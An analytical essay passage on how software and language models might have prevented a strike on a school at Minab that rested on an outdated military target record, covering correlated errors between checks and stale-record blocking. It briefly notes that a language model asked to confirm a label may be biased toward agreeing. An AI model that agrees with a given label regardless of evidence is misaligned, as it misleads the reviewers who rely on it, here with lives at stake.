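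A program that compared new satellite images with old ones might also have missed the school. Many such tools look for recent changes. If this one had compared an image from February 2026 with one from February 2025, it would have found no change, because the school had probably looked much the same for years. It would have had to compare the new image with one taken when somebody last confirmed the record. A tool that finds the date of that confirmation is therefore at least as useful as one that compares images.

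The most promising use of AI at Minab would have been to search analysts' notes in other systems. A language model with access to those notes might have connected the 2019 note to the building and shown it to the planning staff, giving them evidence that the target record did not contain. The model need not have been very reliable, because a person could have read the note and checked the match in a minute.

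Armies can measure whether a second check adds anything. Suppose testers take 100 records of sites that have since become civilian, and each of two programs catches 80 on its own. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second program would catch 80% of the 20 that the first missed, leaving four. But if both tend to miss buildings that still look military, the second might catch only five of those 20, leaving 15 wrong targets, nearly four times as many. Central Command should therefore measure how many of the first program's misses the second one catches, because the second program's overall score doesn't show this.

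The second check should also run without access to the first one's answer. A language model asked to confirm that a building is naval may be biased toward agreeing. It is better to ask what the building is used for, without giving the label, and to stop the nomination if the answers disagree until a person has reviewed it. Better software will make little difference if Central Command lets staff dismiss the new warnings as someone reportedly dismissed the old ones.

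Blocking overdue records requires neither AI nor the ability to recognise buildings. It would have prevented the use of a nine-year-old description, provided that copying or reformatting the record did not reset its date. It would also have ended the dispute over who should have noticed that the description was old.
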